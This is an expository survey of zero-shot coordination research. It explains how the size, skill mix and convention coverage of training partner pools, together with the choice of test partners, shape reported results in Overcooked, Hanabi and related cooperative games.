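# How partner population size and composition change zero-shot coordination results

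## What zero-shot coordination experiments measure

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that cooperates well with a partner it has never met, without any further learning before or during the encounter. Researchers study it mostly in games whose players share a single score. They usually train the agent with one set of simulated partners and then test it with different partners. The results therefore depend on which partners they choose for training and for testing.

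Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, set out the problem in its present form. They asked which training procedure designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, should all adopt if they build their agents separately and cannot consult each other. In this narrow sense, an unfamiliar partner is another agent whose designer also prepared it for unfamiliar partners. Most later work, including the experiments on partner populations, uses a wider sense that covers any partner the agent did not train with, whether human or AI.

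In ad hoc teamwork, a related problem, the agent usually learns about its new teammates during play. In zero-shot coordination, the agent's policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) stays fixed, but it can still respond to a partner. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, recommend that the policy take the whole history of the game as input so that the agent can infer the partner's intentions.

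### Why self-play agents fail with strangers

Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains its weakness with two agents who meet face to face and must pass each other. They pass cleanly if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Suppose a clean pass earns 1 and a collision 0. Self-play finds one of the two solutions, depending on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Either kind of agent scores 1 with its own copy, but pairs from separate runs collide half the time and average 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses the same arithmetic for robots that swerve to avoid each other. The choice of side is a convention, one of several equally good ways to divide or signal work, and partners must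 share it to succeed.

Coordinating with a stranger gets harder as the number of equally good conventions grows. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Guessing gives them 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, self-play settles on one of the nine levers that still pay 1, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during training, and agents trained that way meet on the 0.9 lever. Self-play still scores higher in training, 1.0 against 0.9, so a comparison of training scores alone would favor it.

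Conventions are part of a larger problem, which Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*. A self-play agent controls both sides of the game, so it sees only the situations that its own habits produce. A different partner leads it into situations it hasn't trained for. Unfamiliar situations do less harm in competitive games, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small numerical example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent that plans for the worst in a competitive game expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points, but the pair get 1 when its partner errs.

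### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built to make coordination hard. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each timestep, a cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with the square in front. The pair put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, plate the soup and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points, and the pair try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out.

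Raw scores from different papers often can't be compared directly because the papers use different versions of Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues add up points over 400 timesteps, while Strouse and colleagues use tomatoes and count deliveries over 540.

Five floor plans, or layouts, have become standard, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses all of them:

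- Cramped Room is a small shared space with a single pot, where the cooks easily block each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate kitchen, one closer to the onions and the other closer to serving, and rewards a division of labour to match.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop on which the cooks have to move in compatible directions.
- Forced Coordination splits the supplies between two sides of a counter, so neither cook can serve a soup alone.
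- Counter Circuit is a larger loop where the quick solution, passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round, is not obvious.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers study zero-shot coordination in Overcooked.

Hanabi, the other common test, is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn a player either plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared information tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding recovers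 a token, as does completing a stack, but a game never allows more than 29 hints. Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero; otherwise the team scores a point per card played, up to 25. (Much of the earlier research on Hanabi instead credits the cards played before the third failure.)

Hanabi players can give few hints, so good teams use each one to convey more than its literal content. Even human beginners assume that a partner who points at a card wants them to play it. Trained agents can develop conventions that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Conventions in Overcooked mostly concern where each player goes and which job they do, whereas conventions in Hanabi concern what hints mean, so a partner who interprets them differently is of little use.

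### The two-stage recipe

The usual remedy exposes the agent to many conventions before the test. In the first stage the experimenter trains a set of partners, the training pool, and then freezes them so that their policies no longer change. In the second stage the agent that will face the strangers, known as the ego agent, plays with partners drawn from the pool. It learns a best response to the pool, the policy that scores highest on average across its members. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the objective for a pool of K partners as

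maximise over π: (1/K) × [J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, π_K)],

where J(π, πₖ) is the expected score of ego policy π with partner πₖ. Freezing forces the ego agent to do the adapting. Strouse and colleagues contrast this with population play, in which a group of agents train with one another and tend to end up playing alike, much as a single self-play agent would.

Their own method, fictitious co-play (FCP), is the simplest form of the recipe. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in seed, to collect different conventions. They saved a checkpoint of each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end, to collect different skill levels. They give the population size as 32, but the ego agent trains with 96 frozen policies, three from each agent.

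Four later or competing methods build the partner pool differently. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP, which gives partners a bonus reward for keeping the pool's average policy unpredictable. TrajeDi, by Lupu and colleagues, pushes partners towards different trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), by Yu and colleagues, represents human preferences by giving partners private reward functions with random weights on events such as handling a particular ingredient. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces COLE, which grows the pool during training by adding approximate best responses to a mixture weighted towards the members that are hardest to cooperate with.

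Zhao and colleagues also changed the second stage so that MEP draws the most difficult partners more often, because the ego agent's average score can rise even while it plays poorly with them.

Yu and colleagues motivate HSP with an example where adding more partners of the same kind would probably not have helped. In one kitchen, cooks could make onion or tomato soup, but using tomatoes took many extra steps. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to cook onions. When a new partner tried to make tomato soup, the ego agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. Self-play under the game's own reward leads to onions, so more seeds would most likely have produced more onion cooks.

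### Training pool and test partners

Experimenters choose the partners that train with the ego agent separately from the partners used to evaluate it. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally distinguishes the two groups and attributes the whole difficulty of the problem to generalising from one distribution of partners to the other. For each group, the experimenter chooses the size, the mix of skill levels, the seeds and the layout in which the games take place.

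FCP uses a training pool of 32 agents, while the pool in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has 10. A paper may test with one imitation of a human player or with a dozen trained agents. Training pools usually vary skill by including checkpoints, and test partners can range from random behaviour to expert play. Seeds matter in both groups because they determine which conventions the partners learn, but a test partner from a held-out seed may still have learned a convention that the pool already contains. Experimenters also commonly train the ego agent five times, with a different seed each time.

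Layout is the choice that papers most often keep fixed, by training and testing in the same kitchen. Zhang and colleagues trained partners and ego agents on randomly generated kitchens, then tested them on the five classic kitchens and 100 other generated ones, none of which had appeared in training. Methods trained on a single kitchen failed on the 100 new ones. Earlier tests of those methods had paired the ego agent with unfamiliar partners only in the kitchen where it had trained.

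### Ways of scoring

The most common measure is mean return, the average total reward over many games with a fixed set of held-out partners. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 test partners, selected from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in another. Each partner plays five games in each of the two starting positions, for a total of 120 games per evaluation. The mean depends on which partners are selected. The highest achievable score also varies by partner, which a plain average doesn't account for. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the ego agent's score by that of an approximate best response to the same partner, a ratio they call BR-Prox.

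Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. To test a single method, the experimenter trains agents with several seeds and pairs agents from different runs. This matches the narrow definition of Hu and colleagues, and it exposes private conventions well. On a conference poster, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report that Hanabi agents trained with other-play scored 24.24 out of 25 with themselves and 23.65 with one another. But a method can score well because all its runs learn the same strategy. For example, two other-play agents that both choose the 0.9 lever would earn nothing with a person who chose any other lever.

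Li and colleagues evaluate COLE in cross-play with agents from other methods, which is a harder test. Wang and colleagues object that these test partners may overlap with the training partners of some of the methods being compared. Removing the overlap does not fully solve the problem, because the methods may then face different conditions.

Human proxies make the test more like play with people and take modest effort to build. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained models to imitate the players' moves, a technique called behaviour cloning. They split the recordings in half so that they could use a model of one half in training and a model of the other half in the test. The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck model take a random action. In Forced Coordination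 and Counter Circuit, the proxies played well below the level of an average person, so a high score there shows skill with a weak and rather odd partner.

Some experiments pair agents with human players. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants, Li and colleagues 130, and Zhang and colleagues 73, who played in only two of the five classic kitchens. These trials are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly, but they let researchers ask players which partner they preferred. An advantage measured in simulation can also shrink with real players, as Carroll and colleagues found when they compared agents trained with a human model to self-play agents. The agents trained with a human model did better with both the human proxy and real players, but their lead was smaller with real players.

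A method can do well in one of these tests and poorly in another. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP beat every baseline with all three of their groups of held-out agents. Teiletche and colleagues trained new FCP agents and tested them in Overcooked with four scripted partners. In each of the five runs, the FCP agent scored zero with at least one partner. Their own method did best, but its average score with the worst partner was 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.6. A more varied training pool does not guarantee a better agent either. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse of the Overcooked pools they compared, but the ego agent trained on it coordinated worse with strangers. When a paper reports that a new method outscores an old one, the two have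 often differed in their pools as well as their training procedures, and the researchers have chosen the test partners. It can therefore be unclear whether the gain comes from the method or the partners.

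## How pool size and test partners set a score: a worked example

An idealised game, with every figure calculated by hand, shows how much the choice of partners alone can change a score. The game has ten conventions (K = 10). Each training seed produces one partner, which adopts one of the ten at random and keeps to it. The training pool holds N partners. The ego agent scores 1 with any partner whose convention was in its pool and 0 with any other.

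The most similar published game is the ten-lever game of Hu and colleagues. Each player gets only one pull, so an agent that had practised with five levers would still have to guess among them. In the idealised game, the ego agent doesn't have to guess, because it identifies its partner's convention immediately and without losing any score.

### Ten equally likely conventions

Take a test partner that follows one particular convention. A single seed lands on that convention with probability 1/K and misses it with probability 1 − 1/K. The seeds are independent, so all N of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. The chance that the pool contains the convention, which is also the ego agent's expected score, is therefore

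1 − (1 − 1/K)^N.

This is the pool's expected coverage, the average share of the conventions that N partners include.

| Partners in the pool (N) | Expected coverage | Gain from one more partner (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 32 | 97% | 0.3 |

Returns diminish because a new partner helps only if the pool lacks its convention, and a larger pool is missing fewer conventions. The second partner adds nine points and the thirty-third adds a third of a point, although both take the same compute to train. Collecting all ten conventions takes about 29 seeds on average, since many seeds repeat a convention already in the pool.

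When every convention is equally likely to be in the pool, the mix of test partners does not change the average score, because test partners are equally hard to play with whatever their convention.

### One convention that dominates

Training rarely finds all conventions equally often. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the conventions that self-play reaches as arbitrary and lacking in diversity. Some conventions are also easier to find by chance. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, built a matching game with four conventions that give the same reward but contain one, one, two and six compatible actions. If two players choose among the ten actions at random, they both pick from the six-action group 36% of the time, and from a given one-action group 1% of the time. Self-play in this game produced a pool that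 was heavily skewed towards the largest group.

Suppose one convention in the idealised game arises 90% of the time and the other nine each arise about 1.1% of the time. A pool of eight partners almost certainly contains the common convention. The probability that it contains any given rare one is 1 − (1 − 0.011)^8, or about 0.086.

The score now depends on how the experimenter picks the test partners. A *matched test* uses new partners from the same training procedure as the pool, so nine in ten of them follow the common convention. An *even test* gives each of the ten conventions the same number of partners. For a pool of eight, the expected scores are

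matched test: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.086 ≈ 0.91

even test: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.086 ≈ 0.18.

| Partners in the pool (N) | Average number of different conventions in the pool | Matched test | Even test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Between 8 and 32 partners, the score rises by 0.02 on the matched test but doubles on the even test, where it is still rising at 100 partners. The matched score levels off because few of that test's partners use the conventions missing from the pool. A researcher who ran only the matched test could reasonably conclude that eight partners were enough. Published curves flatten too. In Hanabi, for instance, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports smaller gains from five to eight partners than from two to five.

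The table gives averages over many pools, so a single pool can do worse. About 43% of pools of eight would contain only the common convention, and an ego agent trained with one of those pools would score exactly 0.1 on the even test.

Statisticians call the share of a population that belongs to types absent from a sample the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces work on estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists now use such estimates to judge how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of genetic variation. The usual estimate, called Good-Turing, is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size. A researcher who can sort partners by convention could apply this to a training pool. In the skewed game, a pool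 of 32 contains on average 2.3 conventions that only one partner follows, which gives an estimate of about 7% and agrees with the matched score of 0.93. The estimate is a poor guide to the even test, though, because it weights each missing convention by how often training produces it, so six missing conventions out of ten can add up to a missing mass of only 7%.

A second agent in this example scores 0.6 with every partner, perhaps because it does most of the work itself. It scores lower than the agent trained on the pool of eight on the matched test (0.60 to 0.91) but higher on the even test (0.60 to 0.18), so the choice of test partners alone reverses their ranking. An agent trained on a pool of 32 would still score higher than the second agent on the matched test and lower on the even test. The pool would need 73 partners for its agent to score above 0.6 on the even test.

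The two tests differ in the share of partners who follow the common convention, and the winner depends on that share. With a pool of eight, the pool-trained agent wins when the share is above about 56%, and with a pool of 32 the threshold falls to 43%. The ranking of trained agents can also reverse depending on the test partners. The method that Sriraman and colleagues propose trailed its rivals by up to 5% with partners that held to one convention, but led by 10–50% with partners that could switch between several.

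Which test is fair depends on whom the agent will meet. The matched test suits a designer who expects partners from the same training procedure. Sriraman and colleagues choose an even mix because people's preferences among conventions may differ from those of trained agents. That is a sensible default without data on the people involved, but it is still an assumption. People might mostly follow a convention that training almost never finds, as the tomato cooks did in the kitchen Yu and colleagues describe. If every test partner followed the same rare convention, the agent trained on the pool of eight would score 0.09 on average.

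### Covering distinct best responses

A designer who knew the ten conventions could build one partner for each, and the ego agent would then score 1 on any mix of test partners. With random seeds, the same result takes about 29 partners when the conventions are equally likely and about 255 in the skewed version.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) state the general form of this idea in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible partner in a game. A minimum coverage set is one that would no longer be a coverage set if any policy were removed. They propose a training pool that contains, for each policy in the minimum coverage set, a partner to which that policy is the best response. Training with this pool should push the ego agent to learn every response it could need.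 In the idealised game, the minimum coverage set has ten policies.

The definition counts responses, so partners that behave differently but call for the same response add nothing to coverage. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, likewise warn that if a method varies what partners do without regard to the goal of the task, the partners may learn only variations of one solution. In their approach, LIPO, diversity depends on whether partners are compatible with one another. BRDiv, from *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023), also uses compatibility.

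Even these methods can fill a pool with repeats. Rahman and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each walk to one of four corners, A to D, and earn points according to where both end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to each partner is to go to the same corner, so a complete pool has one partner per corner. LIPO and BRDiv reward a pool when partners do well with their intended teammates and badly with the teammates meant for others. In the complete pool, the intended pairs earn 36 points in total and the mismatched pairs earn 48. A pool with two partners for corner A, two for B and none for C or D earns 40 from its intended pairs and 40 from its mismatched pairs. Both methods therefore score this pool above the complete one under any positive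 weighting of the two terms, even though its four partners cover only two corners.

L-BRDiv, the method from Rahman and colleagues, instead requires each policy to outscore every other policy in the set by some margin when playing with its own partner, which two copies of the same response can't do. They compared the methods in four small games with four seeds each. L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four corners in the game above, and its pools led to clearly better ego agents in three of the four games. In the fourth, a version of the corner game where mismatched agents earn nothing, every method found all the corners and BRDiv finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

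The tests Rahman and colleagues ran resemble the even test, which favours coverage. In their simplest game, the test partners follow six scripts, two for each of the three possible actions. The researchers also set the pool size to the number of distinct best responses, which they knew in advance because the games were small. Nobody has such a count for a full game of Hanabi. In their largest game, where two agents can collect three objects in six orders, L-BRDiv still found only four of the six orders with one seed and five with each of the others. A reported population size gives only an upper limit on the number of responses a pool can teach. Rahman and colleagues note that methods relying on random seeds, such as FCP, do not guarantee that the partners are diverse enough.

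### What the model leaves out

The idealised agent recognises every partner without losing any score. Sriraman and colleagues point out that an agent trained for a whole pool may score less with a given partner than a specialist would, because it has to work out whom it is playing with. This loss can be small. In another of their games, two players choose among eight actions for twenty rounds and earn a reward whenever they match. With partners that never change their action, an agent that guessed in the first round and then copied its partner would average 95.6% of the maximum score, and the FCP agent scored 95.2%. If the game had only one round, the whole score would depend on the first guess.

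Scores of 0 and 1 also leave out partial skill. In the corner game, an agent that had learned only A and B could still earn 6 points with a partner heading for C, compared with 8 for a full match. With partners spread evenly across the corners, it would average 8 points, against 9 for an agent that knew all four. The all-or-nothing rule would have halved its score. The idealised game also has no weaker partners, such as the checkpoints in an FCP pool.

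Network capacity also limits the score. If the ego agent's network could hold only five conventions, its score in the equal-chances game would never rise above 0.5, however many partners the pool had. The curve would flatten just as it does when a pool has covered every convention.

The model also ignores how the ego agent divides its training time. It gives full credit for any convention that appears in the pool even once. In the skewed game, a pool of 32 has about 29 partners with the common convention, and a partner that is alone in its convention gets about 3% of the practice games. Sriraman and colleagues measured the effect of this imbalance in their four-convention matching game by grouping the partners by convention, then drawing a convention at random for each practice game and a partner from that group. On an even test, the return rose by about 40% with the two grouping methods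 that recovered the conventions most accurately. The idealised model would predict no gain, because all four conventions were already in the pool.

More training can make up for thinner practice with each partner, but total training then grows with the pool. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compares populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that develop a language together, and gives each agent the same average number of interactions, 100,000. Total training therefore rises a hundredfold from the smallest population to the largest. Frozen partners don't have to learn from one another, but the experimenter must still choose between fixing total training and fixing training per partner. An extra partner can never lower the score in the idealised game, so if a larger pool does worse in a real experiment, thin practice and limited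 capacity are among the first explanations to check.

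## Fictitious co-play and the effect of weaker partners

Partners in the idealised game differ only in their conventions, which they all follow perfectly, but people also differ in skill. Strouse and colleagues designed fictitious co-play (FCP) to prepare an agent for both differences. When they removed the less skilled partners from the training pool, the ego agent's score with a human proxy fell by more than half, even though the pool still drew on 32 separately trained agents.

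### How the pool is built

The 96 frozen policies in the FCP pool come from 32 self-play agents, each kept at three stages of training. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion timesteps and saved a copy every ten million. From these 100 copies they kept the first, the last and the one that scored closest to half the last copy's score. The ego agent plays each practice game with one of the 96 policies, drawn at random, so on average a third of its games are with untrained partners, a third with half-trained ones and a third with experts. The weaker partners require no extra training because they are earlier copies of the experts. The ego agent's network has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game. A single ego agent learns to play in all five kitchens.

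In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used partners at three skill levels, taken from early, middle and late checkpoints, but they drew them from a smaller pool of only six agents.

### The test partners

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three baselines: self-play, population play with 32 agents, and behavioural cloning play, in which the ego agent trains with a model that imitates people. They tested each method with three groups of partners:

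- **A human proxy.** Like Carroll and colleagues, they imitated recorded games between people, in this case five per kitchen, and used separate models for training and testing.
- **Sixty self-play agents.** These covered five new seeds, four network designs and the three levels of training, so 20 of the 60 were untrained.
- **Five untrained agents**, taken from the 60.

They trained five ego agents with different seeds for each method except population play. For population play, they trained one population and tested five of its members. Each ego agent played ten games in each kitchen with every test partner, or 3,000 games in total with the group of 60. The score is the average number of soups delivered per game. FCP scored higher than the baselines in every kitchen.

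### Removing the weaker partners

Strouse and colleagues then changed the pool in two ways, separately and together. One change was to keep only the final copy of each agent. The other was to vary the partners' networks, giving some a memory and others none, and making some 16 units wide and others 256. All four pools contained 32 agents. The table gives average deliveries, with the standard deviation over the five seeds.

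| Test partner | Full FCP pool | Final copies only | Full pool, varied networks | Final copies only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 9.9 ± 0.6 | 7.0 ± 0.8 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 ± 0.1 | 6.9 ± 0.1 | 11.1 ± 0.4 | 8.6 ± 0.4 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries fell by 56% with the human proxy, 38% with the self-play agents and 88% with the untrained agents.

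The drop with the 60 self-play agents partly repeats the drop with untrained ones, since 20 of the 60 had no training. If the five untrained agents are typical of those 20, they account for about three-fifths of the gap between 11.2 and 6.9 deliveries. With the other 40 partners, which had some training, an agent trained with the full pool would average about 12.5 deliveries, and one trained with only the final copies about 9.9. Practice with weak partners therefore seems to have helped with competent partners too.

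Keeping only the final copies also shrinks the pool from 96 policies to 32, so the drop in performance could come from having fewer partners. An appendix in which Strouse and colleagues varied the number of agents from 4 to 128 makes that unlikely. Training with just four agents and their checkpoints, a pool of 12 policies, led to 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, against 4.7 for 32 experts. The ego agent also had less practice with each policy in the full pool, about 10 million steps compared with about 31 million in the pool of 32, if it trained for a billion steps in both cases.

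Varying the networks made no clear difference when the pool already included checkpoints. Scores were slightly lower with all three partner groups, but within the spread between seeds. The pool with varied networks should have had an advantage with the 60 self-play agents, whose networks varied in the same way. Without checkpoints, varying the networks raised the score with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0. Perhaps small networks without a memory finish training as weaker cooks, so that varying the networks partly substitutes for varying skill. Even so, it recovered less than half of the gain from including checkpoints.

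The ablation removes the untrained and half-trained copies together, so it doesn't show which matters more. The ego agent might learn quite different things from each. With an untrained partner, it has to do nearly all the work itself, while a half-trained partner does part of the job and the ego agent has to work out which part.

### The objection about similar test partners, and the human study

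Two of the three test groups closely resemble the FCP pool. The untrained test agents are new examples of a type that made up a third of the pool, and the 60 self-play agents came from the same kind of training run as the pool, with new seeds. These are close to what the worked example calls matched tests, and they favour the method whose training procedure they share. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP's success with the untrained agents may not be surprising.

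The human proxy is a fairer test because FCP uses no human data. When partnered with the proxy, FCP beat behavioural cloning play, although the latter had trained with a very similar model. But Strouse and colleagues also used scores with the proxy to settle on a population of 32 agents, so the proxy was not completely separate from the design of the method.

The study with people gives better evidence, because people don't come from anyone's training procedure. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants in the United States through the online platform Prolific. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each participant played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen with four different agents. Participants earned ten cents for each dish served. After every two games, they rated which of their last two partners they preferred.

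Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any of the baseline agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In each kitchen, FCP did about as well as the baselines or better. The ablation result also held with people, who delivered significantly more soups with the agent trained on the full pool than with the agent trained only on final copies. This is the paper's most important result for pool composition, because the advantage of training with weak partners appeared with test partners unrelated to the pool.

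Participants also preferred FCP to every other agent, but this result is less clear than the scores. The comparison with behavioural cloning play only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination participants sometimes preferred another agent. They delivered about as many soups with population play as with behavioural cloning play, but clearly preferred behavioural cloning play.

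The human result is limited to short games in the same five kitchens where the agents had trained. It probably also depends on the participants' skill. In a later Overcooked study by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, about half of the 80 participants described themselves as new to the game. Practice with weak partners is likely to be most useful with beginners, and the advantage might be smaller with experienced players. In that study, FCP did not outperform agents trained with an imitation of people, though its FCP pool had only eight agents.

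### What an agent learns from weak partners

An agent that practises only with experts can learn to rely on them. If its partner always plates the soup, for example, it may never learn to deal with a finished soup that nobody has collected. An agent that also practises with poor cooks has to notice when its partner isn't doing a job.

The recorded games in Strouse and colleagues' study fit this account. People stood still much of the time, which FCP agents had seen partners do in training but self-play and population play agents rarely had. FCP agents spent about 35% of their time moving, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which Strouse and colleagues take as a sign that FCP agents got in people's way less. In kitchens with two pots, people and FCP agents used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

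For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the ego agent's internal state, whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. The predictions were better than chance and improved as the game went on, so the agent was picking up its partner's skill from how the partner played. The same classifier failed on an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens, without a partner pool.

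The agent also acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it held an onion and could put it in either of two pots. With a well-trained partner, it used the closer pot, where it could expect the partner to add another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to use the other pot, which needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Something similar may happen with people. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with human partners, the players it labelled as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was weak. Besides having different partners from the self-play agent, the agent had also learned to predict the next state of the game, so the checkpoints are probably only part of the explanation.

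### Other ways to make a weak partner

A checkpoint is weak because its training stopped early, but weak partners can also be produced with less computation. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) train the ego agent with a partner that mixes the ego agent's own policy with a random one, so they don't need to train a population. *PECAN* (2023) keeps the pool but groups its policies by skill, then builds each practice partner by mixing policies from one group. This produces new partners at a controlled level of skill without training more agents, and grouping by skill made the partners more varied.

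Simulated weak partners may still differ from weak human players. People often play fast games badly because they react slowly or miss small changes. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds these limits into its simulated partners. It uses a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. The simulated partners see the game after a delay, can't act again immediately after an action, and overlook small changes in speed and tilt. Their delays and sensitivity vary from partner to partner.

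In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone and pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second on average. The slowed agents pressed them 1.62 times per second and ordinary agents 6.12 times. Across 22 measures of play, the slowed agents were closer to people overall than ordinary agents were, but they still differed from people by well more than groups of people differed from each other.

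Simmons and colleagues then trained ten ego agents with each of four kinds of partner, including an FCP pool of 15 agents at three skill levels, and tested them with new partners of all four kinds. This directly tests the objection about similar test partners. FCP agents averaged 280.1 points with new partners made in the same way as their pool and 232.6 with partners of the other three kinds, a drop of 47.6 (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 70.7).

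About half of that drop comes from the slowed partners, which were the hardest for every ego agent. Without them, the FCP average with unfamiliar kinds of partner is about 258. That is still a clear loss, even though the FCP pool for this game already contained three levels of skill.

When paired with new slowed partners, agents that had trained with slowed partners scored 203.4 points and FCP agents scored about 182.6, but the confidence interval for the difference almost reaches zero. The two methods performed indistinguishably with partners that were unfamiliar to both. It is still unknown whether training with slowed partners better prepares an agent to play with people, which Simmons and colleagues plan to test with 100 participants.

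### A pool without tomatoes

Including partners of varying skill does not add strategies that training never finds. An onion cook saved halfway through training is most likely a worse onion cook. Strouse and colleagues warned that FCP could produce poor partners if a game's reward doesn't match the way people approach the task. One example is Yu and colleagues' tomato kitchen, where every FCP partner cooked onions.

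Liang and colleagues found a related problem in tests with people, using a different method. They built a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, a version of Counter Circuit in which players can make onion or tomato soup. Adding the wrong ingredient to a pot can ruin the dish, so each cook has to work out what the other is making.

One of their pools came from CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar and colleagues. Like LIPO, it looks for partners that are incompatible with one another, but it also guards against partners that simply sabotage the game. An onion cook and a tomato cook can together leave the kitchen in a state they can't recover from, which, according to Liang and colleagues, makes CoMeDi unlikely to keep both in the same pool. None of the eight partners it produced used tomatoes, and neither did the ego agent trained with them.

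The table shows average team scores with people in the two kitchens. "Generated partners" means Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, which trains a generative model on recorded games between members of a pool and then samples new partners from the model.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Generated partners, from the CoMeDi pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
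| MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated partners, from the MEP pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |

The agent trained with the CoMeDi pool scored less than half as much in the tomato kitchen as in Counter Circuit. The agent trained with an imitation of people, learned from recordings of them playing in the tomato kitchen, scored much higher there, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The pools differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the missing tomatoes, but the CoMeDi pool's neglect of one of the two recipes is a convincing explanation for such a large reversal.

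This kind of gap is hard to repair by generating more partners. A generative model can supply the ego agent with unlimited partners, and in the tomato kitchen this raised the MEP score by 38%. But with the CoMeDi pool, the model was trained only on games without tomatoes, and the agent trained with its partners never learned to use tomatoes. The agent's score rose by less than eight points, a result Liang and colleagues sum up as "garbage in, garbage out".

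## Population size and level variety in four games

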